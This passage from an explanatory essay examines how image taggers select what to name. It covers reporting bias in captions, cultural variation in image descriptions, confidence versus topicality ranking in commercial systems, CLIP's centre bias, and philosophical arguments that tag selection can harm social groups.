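Spain and Perona tested the method on artificial lists, for which they knew the true importance of each object. Both versions of the urn model estimated these more accurately than counting first mentions did. The forgetful version was better when the artificial viewers sometimes dropped their first object and equally good when they didn't. However, an urn model had also produced the lists, so the test shows that the method works if people list objects the way the model does, which they may not. In the model, saying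 "desk" barely raises the chance of saying "laptop" next, but real viewers probably go from one object to a related one.

The researchers discuss one such failure, a photograph of Batman and Robin in which everyone names Robin second. His importance would be zero by the definition because he never comes first, though he obviously matters. When they simulated this by moving the second most important object to second place in every list where it came first, the urn model's estimate of its importance didn't fall significantly.

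Spain and Perona score a list of tags by adding up the importance of the objects it names, which avoids rewarding the list for completeness. For the clinic photograph, a list of the eight least important categories, from desk to clock, would have a recall of 73% but capture only 0.25 of the importance. Only two of the clinic tagger's tags, "wheelchair" and "doctor", match categories in the table. Together they capture 0.60 of the importance, if "doctor" counts as naming a person.

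The score can't measure the other two tags, "clinic" and "talking", because the viewers had to name objects. It also counts "doctor", "woman" and "person" as equally good.

### What makes a mention more likely

Spain and Perona also tried to predict an object's importance from the image alone. They outlined the objects by hand and gave a statistical model 30 measurements to choose from, none of which revealed what the object was. The most useful was the distance from the centre of the image to the nearest part of the object. The model also used the object's distance to the points that divide the image into thirds, where photographers often place their subjects, along with its visual saliency and how many other objects overlapped it.

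On 35 new photographs, the model's rankings captured more importance than a ranking by visual saliency, though less than people's own lists did. One of its clearest mistakes was underrating a fire hydrant, which people found more important than its position and appearance suggested.

Position is probably such a good predictor of what people mention because photographers put what matters to them near the centre. Spain and Perona warn that their findings may not apply to pictures that nobody composed. A dashboard camera, for instance, puts whatever is straight ahead in the middle of the frame.

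In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, Berg, Berg and colleagues (2012) studied descriptions instead of lists. They found that an object's size, position and kind all affected whether people mentioned it. They also looked at unusual context. Viewers have more reason to mention a wheelchair on a ski slope, where it is surprising, than in a clinic.

Some influences have more to do with language than with the picture. *The impact of attentional, linguistic, and visual features during object naming* (Clarke, Coco and Keller, 2013), an eye-tracking study, found that whether people name an object depends partly on how common its name is and how closely the object relates in meaning to others. So a viewer might leave out a stethoscope because the word doesn't come to mind. That would lower the stethoscope's measured importance, even though it is the best evidence in the picture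 that its wearer is a doctor.

### What people leave out

The gap between what an image shows and what people mention is called reporting bias. In *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015) roughly estimated its size from 500 photographs whose objects several workers had labelled in detail. On average, a photograph contained 8.04 main objects and a caption mentioned 2.7 of them, about a third.

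Reporting bias is a problem for models trained on captions or on tags from photo-sharing sites. If people seldom mention lamps, a model learns to give "lamp" a low score even when a lamp is in plain view. A low score could mean either that there is no lamp or that people wouldn't bother to mention it.

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, built a model that separates the two. One part estimates whether something is present, and another estimates whether a person would mention it:

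P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent)

The last term is usually small. If the lamp has a 0.95 chance of being present and a 0.10 chance of being mentioned when present, the first term is about 0.10. For a wheelchair with the same chance of being present but a 0.90 chance of being mentioned, it is about 0.86. A photo archive that needs to find every lamp could use the estimate of presence, while a tagger could use the estimate of mention.

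The researchers trained the model only on what people had mentioned, then tested it on 73 COCO categories with complete labels for what was present. An ordinary model had an average precision of 63.7, and the new model's estimates of presence scored 66.8. A model trained on the complete labels scored 76.3, so separating presence from mention closed about a quarter of the gap. The new model's estimates of mention scored almost as well, at 66.5, which suggests that the separation was far from complete.

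In a second test, the model predicted which of 1,000 common caption words people would use, and its average precision rose from 34.0 to 36.3. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the researchers made a word's chance of being mentioned the same for every picture, so a fixed list of interesting and boring objects wouldn't be enough. The model learned that people mention a fence between a bear and a person more readily than a fence at a football match. People also mention the color of a yellow Vespa but not that of a yellow banana, since readers already expect bananas to be yellow.

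### Grice's maxims and the missing details

The banana example fits a theory of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Grice argued that speakers cooperate by following four maxims, usually without thinking about them. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and speak clearly and briefly (manner).

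Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use Grice's maxims to predict what captions will lack. Someone who sees six cats will usually write "a group of cats", because counting takes effort and few readers care about the exact number. A caption for a picture of a dog and a cat won't mention that there are no parrots, and a caption for a picture of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will later fall, because that is obvious. People also tend to avoid writing "a cat left of a dog", because it is unclear whose left is meant and the phrase seems to give the cat special importance for no reason.

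Kamath and colleagues attribute this last problem partly to Grice's maxim of quality. That maxim concerns truth and evidence, so they use the term loosely, but the prediction doesn't depend on the term.

To test their predictions, the researchers searched several collections of captions for keywords such as "right of", and checked samples by hand to remove false matches like "right of way". One collection was LAION, which pairs about two billion web images with their alt text. They also asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions.

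| Type of information | Web alt text in LAION | 100 captions, COCO's instructions | 100 captions, instructions asking for all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, such as "left of" | 0.1% | 8% | 14% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 23% | 39% |
| What is absent | 0.1% | 2% | 52% |
| What comes before or after | 0.2% | 2% | 44% |

People can therefore supply these details when asked. Asking for one type of detail didn't produce the others, and requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to include. The samples are small, but the rise from 2% to 52% is too large to be sampling error.

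Kamath and colleagues explain the effect of instructions with a further idea from linguistics, the question under discussion, which is the spoken or unspoken question that a remark helps to answer. If a picture shows a dog and a cat and the writer knows that the family has just adopted the cat, the caption will focus on the cat. Caption writers for research datasets have no such question to answer and don't know who will read their work, so they can rely only on general habits.

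What is salient to a reader depends on the question they want answered. If the question is "What is happening here?", the useful tags for the clinic photograph might be "doctor" and "talking". If it is "Is there anywhere to sit?", the most useful tag is "chair", even though the chair has an importance of only 0.03. Spain and Perona's measure of importance is based on one question, "What objects do you see?", and may be a poor guide to what matters for others.

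### Whether people from different cultures mention different things

The best-known evidence of cultural differences comes from an experiment Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett published in 2001. According to the University of Alberta's *The "Michigan Fish" Task*, participants watched eight animated underwater scenes twice each, then described them from memory. Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to mention background details such as the colour of the water and the plants.

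It is less clear whether the two groups also see images differently or only report them differently. *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention* describes a dispute in which one team couldn't replicate the cultural differences in eye movements that another team had found. The original team replied that the replication had used scenes with many objects instead of a single main one. In *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, Czech and Taiwanese students mostly looked first at the main object, with no significant difference between the groups. The Czech students then returned to it more often and spent less time on the background.

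For tagging, what people report matters more than where they look, and the evidence on what they report is much broader. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, analysed captions in 31 languages for the same 3,600 photographs. They translated the captions into English, identified what each one mentioned, and checked by hand which general kinds of thing each photograph contained. The figures below show how often, on average, captions mentioned a kind of thing when it was in the photograph.

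| Often mentioned in all languages | Rate | Rarely mentioned in any language | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | Bags | 11% |
| Food | 67% | Clocks and watches | 9% |
| People | 66% | Jewellery | 7% |

So the clinic's clock would probably be unimportant in most countries too. Languages differed most over the sky, plants and mountains, which are usually in the background. Speakers of languages from nearby places had somewhat more similar habits, but the correlation with distance was weak, at 0.34.

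With only about two caption writers per language, one talkative writer could create what looks like a national habit. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English and Japanese captions for a much larger set of COCO photographs, with about 2,100 people writing the Japanese ones. Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as English ones and parts of the body 1.5 times as often. English captions mentioned furniture 1.4 times as often as Japanese ones, and pens and other writing tools twice as often.

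Different instructions could explain part of the difference between the two languages. The English writers had to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, while the Japanese writers had to describe only what was happening and what the picture showed. But the gap for clothing and body parts also appeared in the 31-language collection, where everyone had the same instructions. Shirts were the only kind of clothing with a significant difference in both collections, so these results don't support a conclusion about headscarves.

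The location of a picture also mattered, since captions in all 31 languages mentioned more things in pictures taken in Japan than in those taken in English-speaking places. Part of what looks like a cultural habit may therefore come from the scenes people usually see.

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) analysed seven of the languages in the same collection and found that any two had, on average, 63% of the objects they mentioned in common. Two Americans listing objects in Shore's photographs agreed on about two thirds, so the difference between languages may not all be cultural. The methods were too different for a direct comparison, but people clearly disagree a good deal within a single country.

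A better test compares sets of captions in one language with sets in three, to see whether mixing languages adds anything beyond the variety among individuals. The single-language sets mentioned an average of 2.98 different objects per photograph, and the three-language sets mentioned 4.35, or 46% more. The true difference may be larger, because all the writers could read English and saw the same example caption before they began.

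Culture also affects which human characteristics people mention. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared Dutch, German and English descriptions of about 1,000 photographs. In all three languages, writers often used words like "black" or "Asian" for people who weren't white. Dutch and German writers called someone white only to distinguish them from another person in the picture, and English writers did the same with only five exceptions.

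The researchers suggest that people don't mention what is typical where they live, much as they don't mention that a banana is yellow. They cite an earlier comparison in which English-speaking writers described a woman with a camera as Asian, while Chinese writers described her as middle-aged. In another project, Japanese writers used "foreign" so often for COCO's mostly Western photographs that the organisers changed the guidelines to forbid the word.

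What people mention also depends on what they know. Three of the Dutch writers recognised a view of Paris and mentioned the city or a landmark. None of the Germans or Americans identified the place correctly, and they wrote about a pond, a fountain or a monument instead.

Models pick up these habits from their training data. When Ye and colleagues trained a captioning model on captions translated from Japanese, its output matched other captions from Japanese better than captions from English. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on Japanese and on English text describe images similarly to the two groups of people. A tagger trained mainly on English captions will therefore tend to return what English speakers find worth mentioning, even if a program then translates its tags into Japanese.

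### Tagging without a universal standard

None of the four senses of salience provides a standard independent of the viewer. Even gaze, which seems the most physical, changes with the viewer's task. The datasets don't provide such a standard either. Writers for the 31-language collection had instructions to begin with the most salient objects or people, but had to decide for themselves which those were.

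In object recognition, what counts as complete depends on a category list. Once a developer has chosen the list and rules for borderline cases, the picture determines whether a lamp belongs in the ground truth. In tagging, a developer with a category list still has to decide whose judgement of salience to use and for what purpose.

Another reply is to average importance over all viewers. Averages are useful, and strong agreement about people and animals keeps them from being arbitrary, but they can hide a group's needs. Suppose the poster in the clinic tells patients how to ask for an interpreter, in a language that only a tenth of viewers can read. For those viewers, its importance might be 0.30, with everything else reduced in proportion, which puts it slightly ahead of the people in the image at 0.29. For the rest, it remains 0.04. The average is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.07, which puts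 the poster in fourth place. A tagger that returned only the three most important objects would omit the poster, even though it is the most important object to the viewers who can read it.

Some sets of tags are still better than others. A tag for something that isn't in the picture is wrong for every reader. Once developers specify the readers and their purpose, they can ask those readers what they would mention or want to know, as Spain and Perona did with 25 Americans, and then judge a tagger by the answers. A claim that a system returns "the salient content" of an image is too vague to test if it doesn't specify whose judgement it relies on and for what purpose.

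## Whether tagging systems in use select by salience

Katzman and colleagues hold that image tagging is concerned with salience and object recognition with completeness. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), all four of whom also worked on the Katzman paper, define tagging the opposite way. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, they write that tagging and object detection both aim to identify everything in an image, and that only captioning selects the most salient parts.

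Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote to the captioning paper that developers could build a tagger that returns only the most salient tags, but that in practice taggers often return the tags with the highest confidence. Yet the paper also describes the labels inside a captioning system as capturing "salient aspects of the image", so its usage isn't consistent.

Whether a tagger selects by salience affects the moral argument about its tags. Wang and colleagues point out that deciding what is salient is subjective, which leaves room for treating social groups differently. They see this as a risk particular to captioning, but Katzman and colleagues say much the same about tagging. If a tagger returns only the tags it scores as most likely to be correct, those tags are weaker evidence of a judgement about who or what matters.

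### What companies mean by a tag

Microsoft describes tagging as "not limited to the main subject", and its tags also cover the setting, furniture, tools, plants and accessories. That sounds closer to completeness than to salience, though Microsoft doesn't promise to return everything. It distinguishes tagging from object detection because detection gives locations and tags can include terms such as "indoor". Salience isn't part of that distinction.

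Microsoft's sample output for a picture of a house lists tags in order of confidence, with "grass" first at 0.996 and "house" eighth at 0.973. An app that showed only the top three tags would display "grass", "outdoor" and "building".

Ranking by confidence also tends to put general words ahead of specific ones. Every farmhouse is a building, so a picture can't be more likely to show a farmhouse than a building. In the sample, "building" scores 0.989, "house" 0.973, "cottage" 0.914 and "farmhouse" 0.899. For the same reason, a well-calibrated tagger would rank "person" above "doctor" for the clinic photograph, even if most readers would find "doctor" more useful.

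Two Google products handle relevance differently. Firebase's *Image Labeling* describes a label's score as the model's confidence in the label's "relevance", which merges confidence and relevance. Google's main image service returns two separate numbers for each label, a score for confidence and a "topicality" for relevance. The service's technical reference, Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, gives the example that the label "tower" is probably more relevant to a picture of the Eiffel Tower than to one with a tall building in the distance, even if the model is equally confident that each contains a tower.

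Topicality is therefore meant to measure something very close to salience. For years, though, it seems to have just duplicated the confidence score. A user reported on Google Issue Tracker that the two numbers were always the same, giving an example in which both were 0.9670615 for "tower". Wang and colleagues cited this report as evidence that taggers rank by confidence.

Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* for 23 August 2024 have since announced a new labelling model and state that the topicality field is "now populated correctly". The new model was to become the default after 90 days, so the finding that Wang and colleagues cited is probably out of date. The sample response on Google Cloud's page about labels still shows identical values for topicality and confidence, such as 0.87294734 for "street", but the sample may be old. The release note doesn't explain how Google calculates topicality,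 which could differ from confidence and still be a poor measure of what people find important.

The order of the labels matters more when a service limits how many it returns. Google's default maximum is ten. If more than ten labels pass the threshold, the ranking determines which ten Google returns, whether or not anyone intended it to reflect importance.

### How taggers learn from captions

Even a tagger that ranks by confidence can favour salient things, because its confidence depends on its training labels, many of which come from captions.

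In *Tag2Text* (2023), a program parses each image's caption and turns nouns into tags for objects and scenes, modifiers into tags for attributes, and relationships into tags for actions. From "a smiling doctor talking to a man in a wheelchair", it could extract "doctor", "man", "wheelchair", "smiling" and "talking". *TagAlign* (2023) uses a language model to extract the tags, then converts them into a yes-or-no label for every tag on its list. A picture that contains a lamp is labelled "no" for "lamp" if the caption doesn't mention it.

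During training, the program compares the model's confidence *p* for each tag with that label and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(*p*) if the label is "yes", and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "no"

Suppose the training data contain 100 similar photographs of rooms with a lamp, and ten of the captions mention it. The average penalty for giving "lamp" a confidence of *p* is then −0.10 × ln(*p*) − 0.90 × ln(1 − *p*). A model that correctly gave the lamp a confidence of 0.95 would have an average penalty of 2.70. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when *p* is 0.10, the share of captions that mention the lamp. If 90 captions out of 100 mention a wheelchair, the penalty for "wheelchair" is lowest at a confidence of 0.90.

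With a threshold of 0.5, this tagger would return "wheelchair" and leave out "lamp". Because of reporting bias in the captions, its confidence in an object is an estimate of whether a person would mention that object, even though nothing in the program ranks objects by importance.

Captions also influence the category list. *Tag2Text* keeps the 5,000 most frequent tags from 4 million captioned images, on the principle that frequent tags are more significant. Zhang and colleagues adopted a similar principle for the Recognize Anything Model. But a word can be frequent across millions of captions and still matter little in a particular picture, as "sky" often does. A rarer word such as "stethoscope" might be left off the list even when it is the best clue to what is happening in a picture of a clinic.

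To counter the selectiveness of captions, Zhang and colleagues then treated tags that the captions lacked as missing labels and used an early version of their model to add more. For a set of about 4 million images, this raised the number of tags from 12 million to 39.8 million, or from about three per image to ten. To remove wrong tags, they used a detector to crop the region for each tag, grouped similar regions, and deleted the tags of the 10% of regions that fitted their category worst. The added tags made the labels a good deal more complete, although the early model had itself learned from captions and so probably added mainly things that people mention in similar pictures.

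In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues criticise Google's tagger and another system for returning redundant or less relevant tags, such as "human head" and "property". Both tags can be correct, so the criticism makes sense only if a good tagger should be selective. Zhang and colleagues wanted more complete training data and less cluttered output, but the published tests of their own model counted every listed category in the image, which measures only completeness.

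*Open-Set Image Tagging with Multi-Grained Text Supervision* (2023) introduced a successor, RAM++, which learns from images, tags and whole captions together. When Xie and colleagues tested it on COCO photographs, its precision was 89% and its recall 55%. Its tags were usually right but left out nearly half of what was there, as one would expect from training on captions. This is only weak evidence that the captions caused the omissions, because a high confidence threshold would have the same effect.

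### Models that match pictures with captions

Many current systems build on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP converts each image or piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embedding of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A developer can use CLIP as a tagger by comparing an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a wheelchair".

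The usual way of turning these comparisons into scores makes the categories compete, unlike the separate scores of an ordinary tagger:

score for a category = *e*<sup>*s*</sup> / sum of *e*<sup>*s*</sup> over all categories

Suppose the raw scores *s* are 5 for "person", 3 for "wheelchair" and 2 for "cup", and there are no other categories. Separate scoring gives 0.99, 0.95 and 0.88, so all three would pass a threshold of 0.5. Competitive scoring gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so only "person" would pass.

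Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, measured how much CLIP leaves out. Its average precision over COCO's 80 categories was 36.9, compared with the 65.8 they expected from how often its single best guess was right. They attribute the shortfall to the model's design and its training on captions, which lead it to favour the most prominent object and treat the rest as context.

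Chen and colleagues regard the preference for one prominent object as a defect. To correct it, they cut random pieces out of each image and score the pieces separately. A cup that is tiny in the whole photograph may fill much of a piece, so its score rises. The program subtracts a small correction from the scores for the pieces, keeps the highest score for each category, and uses the results to train a new tagger. Someone who thinks taggers should select by salience might want to keep some of the preference for prominent objects.

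CLIP doesn't always favour what people would mention. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. Each model had to choose among four answers to "What is in this image?": the object, the furniture, both, or something else. "Both" was always correct. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

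| Model | Object on the furniture, near the centre | Object beside or under it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP, larger | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP, high resolution | 97.1% | 69.6% |

All 17 models did worse when the object was away from the centre. The photographs might also have differed in how large the objects looked, so Chew and colleagues made artificial images in which only the position changed, and still found a gap in performance.

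For one pair of photographs, researchers broke each image's embedding down into the words that best explained it. When the dog was near the centre, the words included "table", "dog" and "puppy". When it was at the edge, "dog" and "puppy" dropped from the top of the list, and "woodworking" and "dining" appeared. Most people would surely mention the dog in both photographs. The model's bias towards the centre matches human salience only when the photographer has put the important things there.

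Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the last stage of the model, which condenses information from the whole image into a single embedding. Earlier parts still represented the object at the edge. Drawing a red circle around the dog brought "dog" back into the list of words, though with a low weight.

### Two taggers with the same score

Suppose two taggers each return four correct tags for the clinic photograph. With the viewers' importance values, their results are as follows.

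| | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | person, desk, laptop, chair | person, wheelchair, stethoscope, desk |
| Precision | 4/4 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Recall | 4/11 = 36% | 4/11 = 36% |
| Importance captured | 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.53 | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 |

Tagger A and Tagger B have the same precision and recall, although Tagger A's tags suggest an office and Tagger B's suggest a medical appointment. Tagger B's four tags capture as much importance as any four tags could.

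Tagger A would even score higher than Tagger B on a test that used COCO's category list, so a developer who chose by that score would pick the tagger that left out the wheelchair. Only six of the 11 categories are on the list, and they include "person", "laptop" and "chair" but not "wheelchair" or "stethoscope". If the test ignored tags outside the list, Tagger A's recall would be 3/6, or 50%, and Tagger B's 1/6, or 17%.

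Choosing tags by confidence would work better in this example, but not perfectly. The detector's four highest-confidence categories are person, wheelchair, laptop and desk, which together capture 0.70 of the importance. The stethoscope is left out because it is small and its confidence is only 0.58. A tagger could instead multiply confidence by an estimate of importance. The stethoscope would then score 0.58 × 0.15 = 0.087 and the laptop 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.046, so the stethoscope would replace the laptop. Google's separate scores for confidence and topicality would let a developer do something similar, provided that topicality measures importance.

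### When an omission is an error

Each tagger omits seven categories from the full list, and by that count a missing wheelchair matters as much as a missing clock. If omissions are weighted by the viewers' importance values, a tagger loses 0.20 for leaving out the wheelchair and 0.01 for leaving out the clock. For someone who wants to know whether there is a free seat, Tagger B makes the serious mistake, because it leaves out the chair.

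The picture alone can show that a tag is wrong, but judging a missing tag to be an error also requires a standard for what the tags should include. Microsoft's description doesn't provide one, because a tagger can go beyond the main subject and still leave out almost anything.

A missing tag is also poor evidence of what a system ranks as important. "Wheelchair" might be missing because it isn't on the category list, because the model failed to recognise the chair, because its confidence fell just below the threshold or because ten other labels scored higher. A developer can investigate by checking the list, lowering the threshold and raising the limit on the number of tags. Someone who sees only the finished tags can't tell which cause applies, and may reasonably assume that anything missing wasn't in the image or didn't matter.

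### Three cases that test the distinction

Some tags are meant for training other models, not for people to read. Xie and colleagues used general-purpose models to tag photographs for this purpose. When they asked an open question about a street scene, the answer included "van" and "banner". These words weren't really wrong, but they were useless for training because neither was on the category list. The researchers needed every listed category that was present, and nothing else. On COCO, models trained on tags from their best method did almost as well as models trained on human labels, with an average precision of about 82.7 compared with 83.3.

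Zhang and colleagues suggest another use of this kind, in which a tagger gives a detector the names of objects to find and mark. If the tagger leaves out "cup", the detector won't mark any cups. Both uses need a complete list of tags. Under Katzman and colleagues' definitions, such a list is closer to object recognition without the boxes than to image tagging.

Search can do the opposite and select without tags. A photo library can store an embedding of each picture and compare it with the embedding of the user's query, without producing any tags to read. The embedding still represents some things in the picture better than others, as the dog at the edge of the photograph showed. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that the more objects an image contains, the further its embedding is from that of any one object's name. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise were about as close to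 those names as the real images were. The clinic photograph has 14 objects, so a search for "clock" might well fail to find it.

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) describes an experiment in which models became worse at finding a picture's caption when the researchers put between one and five copies of "This is a photo." in front of the caption. This happened because the models give more weight to the beginning of a text. The researchers note that most of the training captions were single sentences. Photo search works in the opposite direction, from text to picture, but if it has the same weakness, someone who mentioned the headscarf at the end of a long description might get worse results than someone who mentioned it first.

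In the third case, one model, Qwen3-VL, does both tasks. Its answers were more complete but less accurate when it chose from a list of categories than when it answered a separate question about each one. Xie and colleagues explain that when the model writes a list, each word influences the next, so it may add "bus" to a street scene because buses often appear in descriptions of streets. With separate questions, it needs enough visual evidence for each object and tends to miss those that are small or partly hidden.

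An instruction can also force a model to choose what to tag. *OTTER* (2025) describes a tagging project whose prompt allows a model at most three tags per image, each for a distinct concept. The model would have to leave out most of what it could name in the clinic photograph. If the prompt instead listed categories and asked the model to check each one, the same model would be doing object recognition, except that it wouldn't mark positions.

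### Purpose, training or architecture

These cases are evidence against basing the distinction on architecture, meaning how a model is built. The Recognize Anything Model scores its tags separately and still leaves a lot out, and Qwen3-VL can do either task without any change to the model. Architecture does have some effect, since a detector needs a part that produces boxes and competitive scoring makes a model more selective. Wang and colleagues also distinguished taggers from captioning systems by the taggers' fixed lists of tags, but this difference has faded now that general-purpose models can tag without a fixed list.

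Training makes more of a difference, because a model trained on captions tends to tag what people mention, while one trained on labels for every object tends towards completeness. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) acknowledges that an image model trained only on captions will learn only the concepts its annotators mentioned. But training data can mix the two kinds of label, as when Zhang and colleagues tripled the number of tags per image, so the source of the labels doesn't determine whether a system selects by salience or tags completely.

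The distinction is easiest to defend as a difference in purpose. A missing lamp is an error for someone who needs a list of everything in the clinic, but not for someone who needs a short description, even if both use the same model. On this reading, Katzman and colleagues give a standard for judging tags meant for people, while Wang and colleagues give a fair description of how taggers have usually worked. Commercial taggers have mostly ranked tags by confidence, and any salience in their tags comes largely from captions, category lists and length limits. Google's topicality score may be an exception. Confirming this would require asking viewers what they would mention in a set of photographs and checking whether topicality predicts their answers better than confidence does.

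## Why a tag that people read is also a judgement

The clinic tagger may return "wheelchair" because that tag had one of the highest confidence scores, without anyone deciding that the wheelchair matters more than the man in it. But a blind woman who hears the tags through her screen reader doesn't know how the program ranked them, only that, out of everything in the picture, she heard about a wheelchair. Katzman and colleagues think that image tagging has a "unique normative valence", meaning a moral weight of its own, because tags pick out what is salient and people often read them.

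Katzman and colleagues state the claim in only a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A list of tags selects from what an image shows.
2. Readers take the selection to show what is worth noticing.
3. Selections that treat social groups differently change how readers attend to or think of those groups, or are disrespectful in themselves.
4. Either result lowers a group's standing, which is a harm.

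### What a tag list selects

The clinic tagger's four words leave out most of the photograph, and "doctor" is only one of several correct words for the woman. These selections don't have to be deliberate, since confidence thresholds and gaps in the training captions also produce them.

A longer list of tags is less selective. If a tagger returned 200 tags for the clinic photograph, people could infer very little from the inclusion of "wheelchair". The order of the tags would then matter more, because few people would listen to the whole list.

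So the first premise is true, but it also applies to almost any description, including a police report. The moral argument depends on how readers interpret the selection.

### What readers take a mention to mean

If a friend describes the clinic photograph over the phone and begins with "There's a wheelchair", the listener will assume that the wheelchair matters to what is going on, because people usually mention what is relevant. It is less obvious that people assume the same of a program's tags.

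Speech act theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, helps to separate what an utterance does from what it leads to. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to text that AI systems generate. Its basic example is "Can you pass the salt?" The locutionary act is uttering those words in that order. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does by uttering them, in this case making a request. The perlocutionary effects are what happens as a result, and the hearer might pass the salt, pass the pepper or throw the salt across the room.

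Corvi and colleagues count tags as generated language, so the same analysis applies to the tag "wheelchair". On the most natural reading, its illocutionary act is to inform the reader that the picture contains a wheelchair and to imply that this is worth mentioning. If the reader then imagines a hospital patient, that is a perlocutionary effect. Researchers can study the illocutionary act by examining a tagger's output, but they have to study readers to learn about the perlocutionary effect. In this framework, stereotyping is something an output does, while representational harm is one of the output's effects.

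The framework doesn't fit tags perfectly. Corvi and colleagues' examples are mostly whole sentences, such as "Gay people are weird", and they hold that merely mentioning a group does no representational harm. Someone who asks where the local gay community likes to meet mentions sexual orientation without ranking anybody. By that standard, a single tag such as "woman" is harmless. The problem with tags is more often a pattern across many images, such as tagging men for their jobs and women for their looks. Corvi and colleagues leave such patterns to future work.

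In *Order-Based Salience Patterns in Language* (2024), the philosopher Whiteley reports more direct evidence that people infer importance from order. Experiments, mostly with English speakers, suggest that people pay more attention to whatever comes first and take it to be more relevant. Speakers also put what they consider more important first. They say "men and women" far more often than "women and men", but tend to reverse the order when the subject is childcare. Readers also infer power from position. In "Chen and Amir walked to the shops", they tend to see Chen as more active, although only the word order suggests this.

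These experiments used phrases and sentences, so they support the second premise only indirectly. The effect can also reverse, because people tend to remember what came last if a topic is unfamiliar or dull. Readers also use background knowledge to interpret tags. Microsoft's sample tags for a picture of a house begin with "grass", and few readers would conclude that the picture is mainly about grass. But someone who can't see the clinic photograph has nothing to correct the impression that it is mainly about a wheelchair.

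The assumption that people read the tags is weaker for photo search. Someone who searches for "doctor" types the word herself and gets back pictures, so she may never see a tag. She might still infer from the results what doctors usually look like. In that case, the tags influence her by determining which pictures she sees.

### Attention that causes harm and attention that is a harm

The third premise says that a selection can be harmful in two ways, a distinction from *Harmful salience perspectives* (Whiteley, 2022). Whiteley starts from the fact that two people can hold the same beliefs and still attend to different things. Both may know that Jane is socially awkward and gives a lot to charity, but one thinks first of her awkwardness and the other of her generosity. Language can encourage either habit. A newspaper may describe a drawback and a benefit of Brexit in equal detail, but it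 has to put one in the headline, and readers will probably remember that one better.

Whiteley's main example is a man called Terry. When he talks to men, he mostly notices and remembers their faces and what they say. With women, he also notices what they say, but he notices their bodies more. This habit may cause what Whiteley calls instrumental harm, by bringing sexist beliefs to mind or by making Terry more likely to touch women inappropriately. As evidence that small shifts in emphasis can have such effects, Whiteley cites an experiment in which people endorsed more gender stereotypes after the question "How do women lead differently to men?" than after the same question with the sexes reversed.

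Whiteley also argues that Terry's habit would be harmful even if it had no further effects, because attending to a woman mainly as a body disrespects her as a person with thoughts and aims of her own. Whiteley calls this a constitutive harm, because the attention itself is the harm.

Monika Korra, a Norwegian runner who survived a kidnapping and rape, has said that she wants people to know her as a runner, not a rape victim. People who know both facts about her believe nothing false, but she can still have good reason to object to which one they think of first, since she chose running and the rape is something another person did to her.

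*A Woman First and a Philosopher Second* (Whiteley 2023) collects similar complaints from members of marginalised groups. The painter Jean-Michel Basquiat said, "I am not a Black Artist. I am an artist." Nathan Liu, who is blind, got perfect grades, acted in plays and joined many clubs, but felt that other people still saw him as "the blind kid". Whiteley attributes these complaints to a "relative attentional surplus on the wrong property", meaning that other people notice the person's work or character, but notice their social group more.

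Whiteley adds that people can get too much attention as members of a group and too little as individuals, often for the same reason. Whatever departs from the norm stands out, so reviewers call someone a "Hispanic artist" but a white painter simply an "artist". Van Miltenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in image descriptions, whose writers seldom mentioned that someone was white.

The clinic tags are a more extreme case. They give the woman's profession, but for the man they list only his wheelchair. Liu's classmates at least noticed Liu, whereas a reader of the tags might not realise that the man exists.

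Whiteley accepts that context can change whether drawing attention to a feature is harmful. A doctor who concentrates on a patient's body usually does the patient no harm. Emphasising that a chief executive is Black may highlight what that person had to overcome. Similarly, in a photograph of a wheelchair basketball final, the tag "wheelchair" points to a sport that the players chose.

Leaving a social group out of the tags can also be a mistake. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a photograph of women marching for the right to vote, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are correct, but a reader wouldn't know from them that the march had anything to do with women. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem simply by banning words for social groups.

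Whiteley's argument is difficult to apply to tags for two reasons. First, the constitutive harm lies in how someone attends to a person, and a tagger doesn't attend to anyone in the way that Terry does. Its tags can contribute to this harm only by leading a reader to attend to someone in the wrong way. Second, Whiteley is describing habits. One photograph is unlikely to create a habit. The same pattern across thousands of photographs might, but that would have to be tested empirically.

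### Who suffers the harm

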